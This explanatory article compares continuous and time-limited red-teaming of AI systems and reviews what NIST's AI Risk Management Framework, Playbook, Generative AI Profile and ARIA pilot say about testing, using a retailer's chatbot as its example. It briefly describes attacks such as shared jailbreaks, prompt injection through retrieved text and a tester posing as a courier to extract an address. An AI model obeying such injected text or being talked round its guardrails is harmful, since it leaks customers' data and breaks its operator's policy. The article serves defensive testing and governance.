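# Continuous and time-limited red-teaming of AI systems, and what the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says about testing

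## What red-teaming is and how long it can last

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find failures so that the owner can fix them. In AI, people or programs usually try to make a model produce something it should not, such as instructions for a weapon, a stranger's home address, or a refund that no policy allows. Some organisations do this once, in the weeks before a release, while others continue for as long as the system is in use.

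The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that publishes widely used guidance on AI risk. Its glossary of security terms defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The same definition appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found the order's definition strikingly vague because it doesn't specify which failures count, who should take part or what happens to the results. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a stricter definition that reserves the term for third-party evaluation. It places red-teaming within test, evaluation, verification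 and validation (TEVV), the collective name for checking a system. Common usage is looser, since several large AI companies have red teams on their own staff.

Most red-teaming exercises on generative AI follow four steps in practice, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, for which Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can mitigate the failures and test later models for the same failures.

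### How it differs from other kinds of testing

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of questions and scores the answers by the same rule, which makes the scores comparable. A red-teamer chooses each new question based on the model's last answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks from red-team testing, which it describes as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. Under the guidance, red-teaming can include automated tests, such as checks on whether a model refuses forbidden requests. A benchmark gives a rate over a known sample, whereas red-teaming produces examples of what can go wrong. Singh and colleagues warn against treating such examples as a measure of how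 often a model misbehaves in normal use.

Penetration testing is the practice closest to red-teaming, and people often confuse the two. The University at Albany's glossary (2019) defines it as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to get round the security features of an application, system or network. A penetration tester might look for a flaw in a shop's web server that gives access to the customer database, while an AI red-teamer might get the same records by asking the shop's chatbot for them in the right words. In the older security sense, red-teaming is also broader than penetration testing because it covers an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. By that standard, some security professionals doubt that much AI red-teaming deserves the name. One told Singh and colleagues that a lot of it was scanning "for normal things that should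 have been done prior to release".

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, think separating AI red-teaming from cyber red-teaming does harm, because attackers target the weakest component, whether it is a model or ordinary software. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that security teams routinely do.

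Monitoring means watching what customers type in real use, what the system answers and which complaints come in. NIST (2026) treats monitoring after deployment as a separate field, with methods such as field studies and incident tracking. A red team tries to provoke failures before they affect anybody, whereas monitoring detects them afterwards. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) uses a similar division. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming probes adversarial or malicious use, and field testing looks at how the system behaves with human users in realistic settings.

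### Where the term comes from

The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army in which red pieces stood for the enemy, though their source is a popular-history website. There is firmer evidence that by the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the people who modelled Soviet behaviour, with a blue team standing for the United States.

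Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. NIST's *red team* entry still describes it this way, as an authorised group that emulates an adversary to show the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. The term gained a second meaning after the attacks of September 2001. The US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge assumptions and argue against the prevailing plan. Majumdar and colleagues consider this central to red-teaming, and they complain that AI companies leave it out by testing only what they have already built.

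Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022 the method spread among the large developers, with DeepMind using one language model to write test cases against another and Anthropic paying crowdworkers to attack its models. In August 2023 organisers at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, invited the public to look for 21 kinds of failure in models from eight developers. By then red-teaming had expanded beyond security teams' traditional job of protecting computers from intruders. Singh and colleagues point out that a generative AI system's own output can cause harm, including to people who were not trying to attack anything.

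### One assistant from plan to retirement

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages from the first plan for a system to its retirement. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) calls for testing throughout the lifecycle, which Majumdar and colleagues divide into seven stages, each with work for a red team. Suppose a retailer wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders, returns and refunds. The retailer pays an AI developer for access to a model rather than training its own, and builds the rest of the assistant around it.

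At **inception**, a red team can only challenge the idea, asking whether the job needs AI at all and what the assistant must never do. The retailer might answer that it must never show one customer another's address or promise a refund outside the policy. During **design**, the retailer decides what the assistant can access. Permission to look up orders and permission to issue refunds carry different risks, and a red team can work out on paper how a customer might exploit each. Design is also the time to plan for logs and an off switch, which are harder to add later.

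At the **data** stage, a retailer that rents its model cannot see the training data, which stay with the developer. It does control its help articles, returns policy and archive of old chats, so a red team would ask who can edit the articles and whether the chats contain personal details. In **development**, staff write the assistant's standing instructions, connect the order database and add guardrails, which are rules, filters, classifiers or trained refusals meant to stop unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. The red team then has a working system to attack.

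A release gate comes before **deployment**, where test results determine whether the retailer may release the assistant or, later, update it. **Maintenance** is the long period after release, when the assistant is in daily use and conditions gradually diverge from what its builders assumed. Work remains even at **retirement**, because logs and backups still hold customers' details and the record of past failures is worth giving to whoever builds the successor.

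### What can change after release

The assistant that passes testing in March may be a different system by June. The retailer makes some of the changes itself. It rewrites the assistant's instructions for a holiday promotion, adds help articles, and connects a new tool. Any text the assistant retrieves, including those articles, could carry an attack, because a language model receives its instructions and its other input in the same stream and can mistake one for the other. If the new tool lets the assistant issue refunds, when before it could only discuss them, its errors can lose the retailer money.

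Other changes come from outside, and the retailer may not hear of them. The developer can replace the model or alter how it runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that changes to a provider's configuration can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. Customers bring new languages, habits and requests that nobody tested. Attackers also learn from one another. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were sharing jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's guardrails, on social media and on the code-sharing site GitHub. A new jailbreak can make last month's test result obsolete even if the system has not changed, which is one reason Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to update their profiles of likely attackers frequently.

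### Campaigns and continuous programmes

A time-limited red-teaming campaign has a fixed start, end and scope, and produces a report. A continuous programme runs for as long as the organisation develops and uses the system, with testing on a schedule and whenever something changes.

| Feature | Time-limited campaign | Continuous programme |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Start and end dates set in advance | As long as the system is in development or use |
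| Scope | Agreed beforehand, usually for one version | Revised as the system and its attackers change |
| Who tests | A team assembled for the occasion | Standing staff and automated tools, with outside specialists at intervals |
| What starts a test | A planned date, often a coming release | The schedule, or a trigger |
| What happens to a finding | It goes into a report, and the owner decides what to fix | Staff track it, fix it, check the fix and keep the attack as a regression test |

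A trigger is an event, such as a model update or a new tool, that requires a new round of testing. A regression test is a past failure stored as a test and rerun after every change. If a tester once got the retailer's assistant to reveal an address by posing as a courier, the team saves the tester's message and sends it again after each update to check that the assistant doesn't reveal the address.

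The campaign is the older form, and its rules are well worked out. Before work starts, a security team and the host organisation agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the legal protections and what the team must deliver. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same. Campaigns tend to be timed around releases. Most of the practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, largely in 2023, thought red-teaming was most effective before deployment and after other assessments. One said her team red-teamed only major releases, because a full exercise for every small adjustment would cost too much and slow down experiments.

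Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from the early years of generative AI and found that time limits varied with who did the testing. Crowds of recruited testers had a limit for each person or task, while hand-picked experts were less restricted. Some exercises had a single round. In others, the results of one round determined the focus of the next. Repeated rounds alone do not make a programme continuous, because it can still end with nobody responsible for testing the next version.

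The last row of the table matters most for whether the exercise does any good. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it and verify that the fix has not caused a new problem. Without these steps, they argue, red-teaming is a performance. Problems are harder to fix in AI than in ordinary software, where a small code change is often enough. Many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the retailer may have to limit what the assistant can do, for instance by sending refunds above a certain sum to a human. A developer that has published its model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, has even fewer options because it cannot recall the copies. Campaigns can also supply material for later tests. Anthropic ran one of the six exercises with crowdworkers and released the 38,961 attacks it produced to help others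 test their models.

### Three meanings of "continuous"

"Continuous" red-teaming can mean three different arrangements, which find different problems. The first is automated attacks that run constantly or every night. Cybersecurity firms sell this as Continuous Automated Red Teaming, in which software assesses an organisation's defences in real time, replacing periodic assessments by people. The second is frequent scheduled rounds, monthly or quarterly, with people involved. The third is testing only when a trigger occurs.

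Suppose the retailer holds a round on the first day of every quarter and the developer replaces the model the next day. The assistant then runs for about three months on a model that nobody has red-teamed in this setting. Holding a round after every model update would prevent this, provided the developer announces the update, but a new jailbreak spreading among customers wouldn't trigger a round. A nightly automated run could catch the jailbreak if the attack program contains it or can discover it. Many organisations combine these schedules and hold campaigns as well. The retailer might hire an outside team before launch, rerun its regression tests every night, call in human testers whenever the assistant gets a new tool, and bring the outside team back once a year.

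How an organisation should divide its budget between continuous and time-limited red-teaming depends on three questions on which specialists disagree. The first is whether a fixed set of guardrails can hold against an adaptive attacker, someone who studies a particular defence and changes approach in response. The second is how quickly a test result loses its value as time passes, attempts accumulate and the system changes. The third is how much of the attacking an organisation can automate before it starts to miss failures that only people would have thought to look for.

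## What the NIST framework asks for at each stage

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a document of about forty pages, offers organisations official guidance on when to test an AI system. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework, and the agency took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before publishing it in January 2023. It applies to AI of every kind and in every industry, so it covers both a bank's credit model and the retailer's assistant.

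The framework is voluntary, so an organisation can adopt all of it or only the parts that fit its resources, and the text contains no penalties for ignoring it. NIST set out to make it "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", so it describes results an organisation should reach and leaves the method open. For example, an organisation should evaluate its system's security and document the evaluation, but the organisation decides how many attacks to try and for how long.

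### How the four functions fit together

The core of the framework lists 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, under four headings, which it calls functions. GOVERN covers the organisation, including its policies, training and who is responsible for which decision. MAP covers the system's context, meaning what it is for, who will use it, which outside components it contains and whom it could harm. Most of the testing comes under MEASURE. MANAGE covers what the organisation does about the results, from fixing a fault to switching the system off.

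For the retailer's assistant, GOVERN might mean naming a manager responsible for it. Under MAP, staff would list the ways it could do harm, such as revealing an address or promising a refund outside the policy. Under MEASURE, they would test how easily a customer can make either happen. Under MANAGE, they would decide whether the results are good enough for a release, and what to do if an address gets out anyway. NIST expects most users to set up GOVERN first, start on MAP and then continue to MEASURE or MANAGE. It allows other orders and advises users to keep moving between the functions.

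That advice matters for testing because several MEASURE subcategories, including those on safety and security, concern risks "as identified in the MAP function". If the retailer never considered that customers might get the assistant to write abusive messages in the company's name, a team working strictly from the MAP list would not test for that. Red-teamers are useful partly because they find failures that nobody listed, which the retailer would then need to add to MAP.

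NIST also publishes an online companion called the Playbook, which suggests actions for each subcategory. Its chapter on testing, *Measure*, is voluntary, like the framework, but much more specific.

### Testing from design to operation

The framework's plainest statement on timing is in Section 5.3: "AI systems should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation". It does not define "regularly", so either yearly or hourly tests would fit the wording.

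In Section 2, NIST justifies repeated testing by saying that regular TEVV allows for "both mid-course remediation and post-hoc risk management". Mid-course remediation means correcting a system while work on it continues. If testers find during development that the assistant can read every customer's orders, staff can narrow its access before launch. Post-hoc risk management means dealing with a risk after the fact, such as by finding out which customers' orders the assistant has already shown to strangers. A retailer that tests only after launch cannot correct faults before customers encounter them.

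A system still needs testing after launch, even if it did well in earlier tests. NIST warns in Section 1.2 that risks measured in a lab or other controlled setting may differ from those that emerge in real use. For example, the retailer's testers might write in clear English, while its customers type on their phones, paste in emails from couriers and switch languages halfway through a message. Some risks may also be latent at first and grow as the system changes.

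The same section covers bought-in components, which complicate measurement because the developer and the deployer may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods. The retailer therefore cannot assume that the developer's test results for the model also hold for the assistant. It would also be wrong to treat an unmeasured risk as small, because NIST says that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

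Appendix A lists TEVV tasks for four stages of the lifecycle. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the retailer.

| Stage | TEVV tasks in Appendix A | Example for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design, planning and data | Check the assumptions behind the design, the data collection and the measurements against the intended use | Check whether the old chats represent the customers who will use the assistant |
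| Development | Validate and assess the model | Test whether the rented model applies the returns policy correctly |
| Deployment | Validate the system in production; test and recalibrate its fit with other systems, the user's experience and its compliance with legal and ethical requirements | Test the assistant with the real order database and the real handover to human staff |
| Operation | Monitor and test; have subject experts recalibrate models; track incidents and errors; detect emergent properties; provide redress | Review wrong refund promises, compensate the customers and test the corrected version |

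Validation here means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so the same model can pass at one business and fail at another. Verification usually means checking that the builders followed the specification. NIST recommends that the people who verify and validate a model be separate from those who build and use it, and ideally also from those who test and evaluate it. A small retailer may struggle to find that many people. NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges from large ones, but it offers them no simpler arrangement.

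Retirement has no testing task in Appendix A. It comes under GOVERN 1.7, which covers phasing systems out safely.

In Appendix B, which describes how AI differs from traditional software, NIST acknowledges that it is hard to test AI systems regularly and to decide what to test, because they are not subject to the same controls as traditional code. NIST also notes that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance because data and conditions drift.

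### Before release

Under MEASURE 2.3, the organisation measures the system's performance, in numbers or in words, and demonstrates it under conditions similar to those of real use. In the Playbook, NIST suggests documenting how the test setting differs from the real one and also testing in "non-optimized conditions". For the retailer, these could include misspelt messages, a slow order database and angry customers.

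MEASURE 2.6 covers safety. Before deployment, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when someone pushes it beyond the limits of its knowledge. For example, if the order database goes down, an assistant that fails safely passes the customer to a person instead of guessing where the parcel is. The Playbook's suggestions include running simulations before testing in production, stress-testing the system beyond its known limits, and recreating the conditions of past incidents and near-misses. It also suggests chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

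Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives, and NIST does not prescribe a level. If two retailers each found that their assistant revealed an address in 2 of 1,000 attack attempts, one could release its assistant and the other could hold its assistant back, and both decisions would be consistent with the framework. But where severe harm is already occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says that development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

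Under MEASURE 2.7, the organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the evaluation. Security includes preventing unauthorised access to a system and its data, while resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected event. NIST also includes adversarial use, abuse and misuse of a model under resilience. MEASURE 2.7 therefore covers a customer who talks the assistant into revealing an address as well as an intruder who breaks into the web server.

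Under MEASURE 1.3, organisations can use internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. They also consult users, specialists and affected communities as far as their risk tolerance makes this necessary. A separate team may not be independent, and the Playbook suggests checking whether testers have enough standing and resources, and whether the process gives people an incentive to identify risks. A bonus that depends on meeting a launch date, for example, gives testers an incentive to overlook them.

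Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. This works as a release gate, although NIST does not use the term or set a pass mark. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure, so the people making the release decision can see which risks the test results don't cover.

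### In use

Once customers are using the assistant, the retailer monitors how it and its components behave, as MEASURE 2.4 describes. In the Playbook, NIST suggests comparing figures from daily use with those from tests before release, setting alerts for when the two diverge, and collecting real cases for later tests. Suppose the assistant passed 5% of chats to human staff during testing but passes on 15% in May. Staff would then have a reason to look for a fault, though they couldn't identify it from the increase alone.

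Monitoring would miss a weakness that no customer has yet exploited. MEASURE 2.6 helps because it calls for the system's safety to be evaluated "regularly", during operation as well as before release. Under MEASURE 3.1, the organisation assigns people and methods to identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, using evidence such as the gap between intended and actual performance. If customers began sharing a new jailbreak for shopping assistants, the retailer would record it under MEASURE 3.1 even if nobody had yet used it on the retailer's own site. MEASURE 3.2 has the organisation consider other ways to track risks that are hard to measure with existing techniques.

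Tests and guardrails also become less effective over time. Under MEASURE 1.2, the organisation regularly assesses whether its metrics are still appropriate and whether its existing controls still work. Under MEASURE 2.13, it evaluates how effective its TEVV metrics and processes have been. The retailer might discover through MEASURE 1.2 that its filter no longer stops people who pose as couriers. Through MEASURE 2.13, it might discover that customers fooled an assistant within a week of it scoring well on the retailer's tests. If the assistant passes every test for a year, it may be robust, or the tests may have become too easy. NIST warns that people can oversimplify measurements or game them.

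The rented model comes under MANAGE 3.2, which has organisations monitor the pre-trained models they build on as part of regular maintenance. This gives the retailer a reason to check the model for changes, but it doesn't oblige the developer to announce them. For a system that depends heavily on an outside supplier, GOVERN 6.2 also covers contingency plans for failures or incidents in high-risk third-party data or AI systems.

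MANAGE 4.1 combines this work in a plan for monitoring the system after deployment. The plan includes ways to collect and evaluate users' input, handle appeals, override the system, respond to incidents and manage changes. The change management part is a good place to list triggers for red-teaming, such as a new refund tool. MANAGE 4.2 asks the organisation to include measurable activities for continual improvement in its updates and to consult the people affected regularly. If the retailer says it learns from complaints, it should be able to show that wrong refund promises became rarer after an update.

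### After a failure

MANAGE 2.3 covers the procedures for responding to and recovering from a risk that nobody foresaw. The organisation cannot plan for the particular problem, so it has to decide more general matters in advance, such as who receives the report, who may restrict the system and who tells the customers.

MANAGE 2.4 covers the means to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. The retailer might disconnect the order database, go back to an earlier version or take the assistant offline. NIST specifies that people must be assigned these responsibilities and understand them. Otherwise, the only employee on duty overnight may not know whether she is allowed to turn the assistant off. Under MEASURE 2.6, the Playbook advises practising incident response and measuring how long it takes. A red team can help by staging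 an incident.

Suppose a customer gets the assistant to reveal a stranger's address. Staff disconnect the order lookup under MANAGE 2.4 and follow the procedure under MANAGE 2.3. MANAGE 4.3 covers telling the people affected and tracking the incident. The testers then need to find out why their tests missed the attack, which MEASURE 2.13 covers, and the developers put a fix into the next update under MANAGE 4.2.

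Neither table includes rerunning the attack once the fix is in place. NIST comes close to recommending regression tests in the Playbook, where it suggests testing under conditions similar to those of known incidents.

### Whether the framework requires continuous red-teaming

The AI RMF does not require continuous red-teaming, although people sometimes summarise it that way. The framework is voluntary, and the word "red-teaming" does not appear anywhere in it, including the MEASURE and MANAGE tables and the appendices. The closest passages concern security in general. NIST mentions tampering with training data, the theft of models, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. GOVERN 4.3 covers practices that enable AI testing but does not specify the kind of testing.

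The misunderstanding may come from Section 5, where NIST writes that "Risk management should be continuous". Risk management is much broader than red-teaming, so the retailer could manage risk continuously by reading logs and complaints every day while attacking the assistant only once a year. For tests, NIST's word is "regularly". MEASURE 2.6 applies it to safety evaluations, but MEASURE 2.7, which covers security and resilience, gives no timing. The general sentence in Section 5.3 presumably covers security too, but it would be hard to derive from it a duty to attack the assistant constantly.

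The tables also set no frequency. GOVERN 1.5 leaves the organisation to determine how often it reviews its risk management. The Playbook likewise leaves the organisation to work out and document "what is an appropriate interval for checking" whether a system is still accurate and unbiased, given its purpose. NIST does say that the highest risks should get the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. On that principle, an assistant that can issue refunds should get more testing than one that only gives opening hours.

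Under MEASURE 2.7 of the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations use red-team exercises to test a system under attack or stress, measure its response, study how it fails and see whether it can return to normal. They can also use the exercises to check whether a system performs as well as its supplier or builder claims. They then document the results and the range of conditions they tested.

The suggested security metrics include "time-to-bypass", the time an attacker needs to get round a defence. This is useful when no defence is likely to hold for ever. Suppose testers took four hours to get an improper refund promise out of the assistant in March, and twenty minutes in June. A pass-or-fail test would record both as failures, but the shorter time shows that the attack has become much easier, either because the assistant changed or because the testers learned better methods.

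Several of the Playbook's other suggestions only make sense if security work continues after release. It suggests that organisations adjust their defences in response to tests and events in production, and share information about attack patterns with incident databases and others that run similar systems. NIST also describes documenting red-team results as part of "continuous improvement efforts". But it does not specify how often to run exercises, and an organisation could follow all this advice with one campaign a year.

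CISA gives a better argument for including red-teaming in regular testing, since it calls AI red-teaming "a foundational component" of safety and security evaluation. If that is right, an organisation that never attacks its own system has a gap in its TEVV. But this view is CISA's and does not appear in the AI RMF.

The framework supports recurring testing that involves people who did not build the system, and continued tracking of new risks. A campaign before launch with no testing afterwards falls short of this. A yearly campaign with other tests and monitoring in between could meet it, as could a continuous programme. NIST dealt with red-teaming more directly in later documents, including its 2024 profile for generative AI.

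### The revision of the framework

NIST had planned a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, however, the White House tasked the agency with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice at the top of the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", but it covers workforce diversity under GOVERN 3 and the environmental impact of AI under MEASURE 2.12. Removing those passages would not affect the subcategories on safety, security or monitoring.

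NIST has begun to use "super intelligence", or SI, for the field it used to call AI, including ordinary systems such as the retailer's assistant. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency has since renamed, still links to the AI RMF.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. Under version 1.0's numbering rules, the first digit changes only with a major revision, so NIST evidently considers the draft more than a set of deletions. The announcement's diagram still includes Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Playbook is due for an update after the framework. Organisations that cite a subcategory such as MEASURE 2.7 in a policy or contract would benefit from adding the version number, because the numbering or wording may change.

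## NIST's later guidance on red-teaming and evaluation

NIST published the AI RMF two months after ChatGPT's release, and the framework says little about how to attack a chatbot. The agency has since addressed red-teaming explicitly in a series of voluntary documents, some final and some still drafts.

### The Generative AI Profile

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) applies the functions of NIST's 2023 framework to generative AI. NIST wrote it to carry out President Biden's executive order and released the final version in July 2024, after a draft in April. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including leaks of personal data and help with biological weapons. For many of the framework's subcategories, it lists actions an organisation could take against those risks.

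More than ten of the actions mention red-teaming. Under MEASURE 2.7, on security, NIST suggests using it to test whether a system can withstand prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads. Red-teamers can also check whether the system would help someone attack others, such as by writing phishing messages. Under MEASURE 2.10, on privacy, they try to extract training data and confidential information. Under MEASURE 2.11, they look for bias with counterfactual prompts, which change one detail and keep the rest the same. The retailer's testers could send the same complaint under two customers' names and compare the refunds the assistant offers.

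This is much broader than security testing. It also needs different people, since someone who is good at prompt injection may not know which answers a customer would find insulting.

#### Before release

NIST wrote the profile with a public working group that focused on governance, content provenance, incident disclosure and pre-deployment testing. This focus helps explain why the fullest passage on red-teaming, in Appendix A, covers testing before release. NIST notes there that red-teaming can also be done after release.

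NIST acknowledges that the available tests are weak. Organisations may apply them unsystematically, or under conditions that don't match real use. A model that passes a bar exam may still be unreliable at legal work. Similarly, a tester who jailbreaks a customer-service assistant into promising a refund does not learn how often it misstates the returns policy to honest customers. Testing is also difficult because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and people use the same model for very different purposes.

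NIST describes four ways to staff a red team:

- **General public:** ordinary users, sometimes with instructions, who bring their own experience to the task. NIST thinks this can work better with large groups.
- **Experts:** specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity.
- **A combination:** for example, experts check or rewrite the prompts that members of the public have written. NIST recommends this where specialists are hard to recruit.
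- **People and AI:** a generative model does some of the attacking. NIST says this can cost less than using people alone, and that people and models may be better at drawing out different kinds of harm.

For the retailer, a general-public team could be fifty customers with a voucher each, while an expert team could be two people who know how refund fraud works. NIST doesn't cite an experiment comparing the four types of team or specify a number of testers or hours. It says a team should know the field and the culture in which people will use the system, and that a demographically and professionally varied team can find flaws in more contexts. It also suggests checking that the testers are not directly involved in developing the same model, which is firmer than the AI RMF's general preference for separate teams. Finally, it suggests keeping a record of the testers' instructions. Without one,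 a later team can't tell whether an earlier team found no address leaks because there were none or because nobody had asked it to look.

The profile also goes further than the framework on release decisions. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance, which they choose themselves, and review them as part of a "go" or "no-go" decision. After the decision, an organisation can measure the share of recommendations from security checks that it has carried out. A retailer that has carried out 12 of 20 recommendations has a rate of 60%, but that figure would be misleading if the other eight included fixing the address leak.

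For the technical work, NIST points to Dioptra, free software it released on the same day as the final profile. NIST says Dioptra could help users and developers measure how certain attacks degrade a system's performance.

#### After release

The AI RMF gives no timing for security evaluations under MEASURE 2.7. In the profile, NIST fills much of that gap with suggestions that a single campaign before launch would not satisfy. It suggests regular checks that security measures still work, regular evaluation of ways to bypass safety measures, and adversarial testing "at a regular cadence". It also suggests policies for having internal and external evaluators assess safeguards both before deployment and on an ongoing basis.

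Several actions respond to events instead of the calendar. Together they come close to a list of triggers.

| What changes | What NIST suggests | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation fine-tunes a supplier's model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data | Re-evaluate the model and verify that its safety and security controls still work | The retailer trains the rented model on old customer chats |
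| The organisation adds retrieval, so that the model looks up documents before it answers | Reassess the model's risks | The assistant starts to search the help articles |
| The system moves to a new domain | Re-evaluate the risks, and set up warnings for uses that break earlier assumptions | Staff start to use the assistant for questions from job applicants |
| A supplier's model gets a use that the first tests did not cover | Reassess the model's risks | The assistant starts to issue refunds |
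| The system operates in novel circumstances | Review the guardrails and the original reasons for judging the system safe | A postal strike brings thousands of angry customers |

The retailer can act on these only if it knows about the change. NIST partly addresses this problem by suggesting contract clauses that let an organisation evaluate a supplier's processes and that request notice of serious incidents. A routine model update isn't an incident, so the retailer would do well to ask for notice of updates too.

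### The ARIA pilot

The profile leaves open how much red-teaming adds to other tests. In a pilot of its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) tried model testing, red-teaming and field testing on the same applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the final report, AI 700-2, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (November 2025).

The applications worked in one or more of three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk:

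- In **TV Spoilers**, a chatbot discusses a series without giving away the plot. The plot stands in for personal data, trade secrets or dangerous information.
- In **Meal Planner**, it suggests meals that fit a user's diet and preferences. This stands in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- In **Pathfinder**, it helps to plan a trip. The risk here is that a model states falsehoods with confidence.

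NIST counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as guardrail violations, so an application could not do well by refusing everything. Under the same rule, the retailer's assistant would fail if it told a stranger where a parcel was or refused to give that information to the customer who ordered the parcel.

For model testing, NIST used a fixed list of prompts, three on television, eight on meals and five on travel. NIST told red-teamers to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort the attacks took and whether they changed strategy. Field testers began with a free conversation on any topic. They then used the applications for their intended purpose, for as long as they wanted, and filled in a questionnaire.

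Seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations, and four of them assessed risk. Of 964 risk annotations, 185 recorded a guardrail violation and 445 recorded none. In 111, the annotator could not tell, and the remaining 223 contain no decision because of the answer to an earlier question. A smaller set that NIST describes as calibrated had 49 violations and 218 non-violations. These figures are not attack success rates, because they combine all three kinds of test and two annotators could label the same conversation. But the difficulty of recognising failures suggests that an organisation should define what counts as one before it measures how often they occur.

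NIST also combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It gives three examples of these scores, all about whether an application is valid and reliable.

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
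| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different kind of test produced the highest score each time. The fixed prompts found almost no problems in application A, but the red team and the field testers both found more. Application B did worst with the field testers, who weren't trying to break it. Their own opinions contributed a good deal to that result, giving a score of 5.00, whereas the annotators' labels for the same sessions gave 3.58.

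Application C did worst on the fixed prompts, although a red team might be expected to find the most problems. The prompts included requests for a burger recipe that suited a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a taste for nearly raw meat. A fixed list ensures that someone raises each known danger, whereas people who improvise may never do so.

The evidence is thin. NIST warns against comparing the scores across applications, because each application did a different task, and it has yet to add measures of uncertainty. A gap such as the one between 2.88 and 2.36 may therefore mean nothing. The scores also don't show which failures one kind of test found and another missed. Still, the three examples give an organisation a reason not to spend its whole budget on red-teaming. In NIST's terms, field testing can also show whether, how often and for whom an interaction had a good or bad effect, which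 attacks cannot. Mark Przybocki of NIST made the wider case for human testers, telling GovCIO Media that both red-teaming and field testing can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

The pilot provides no evidence on how often to repeat the tests, because NIST did not set out to measure how the applications changed over time.

### The outline of a testing standard

While the ARIA team was preparing its report, another group at NIST was trying to define the terms used in AI testing. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines an international standard on TEVV, and the agency took comments on it until 12 September 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST writes and hands over to private standards bodies. This one would go to the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI work of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.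 If they take it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor.

NIST uses "evaluation" as the general term for judging how far a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, and it must follow a specified, repeatable procedure. By that definition, a red-teamer who makes up each message in response to an AI assistant's last answer is evaluating the assistant but arguably isn't testing it. Rerunning a stored attack from an earlier session would count as testing. NIST also observes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with the term's use in other fields, and it wants the standard to avoid such inconsistencies.

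The outline also gives a reason to repeat evaluations. NIST describes their results as "time-bound", especially in AI, where both systems and their surroundings change. Each result should therefore include the date and the version of the system tested.

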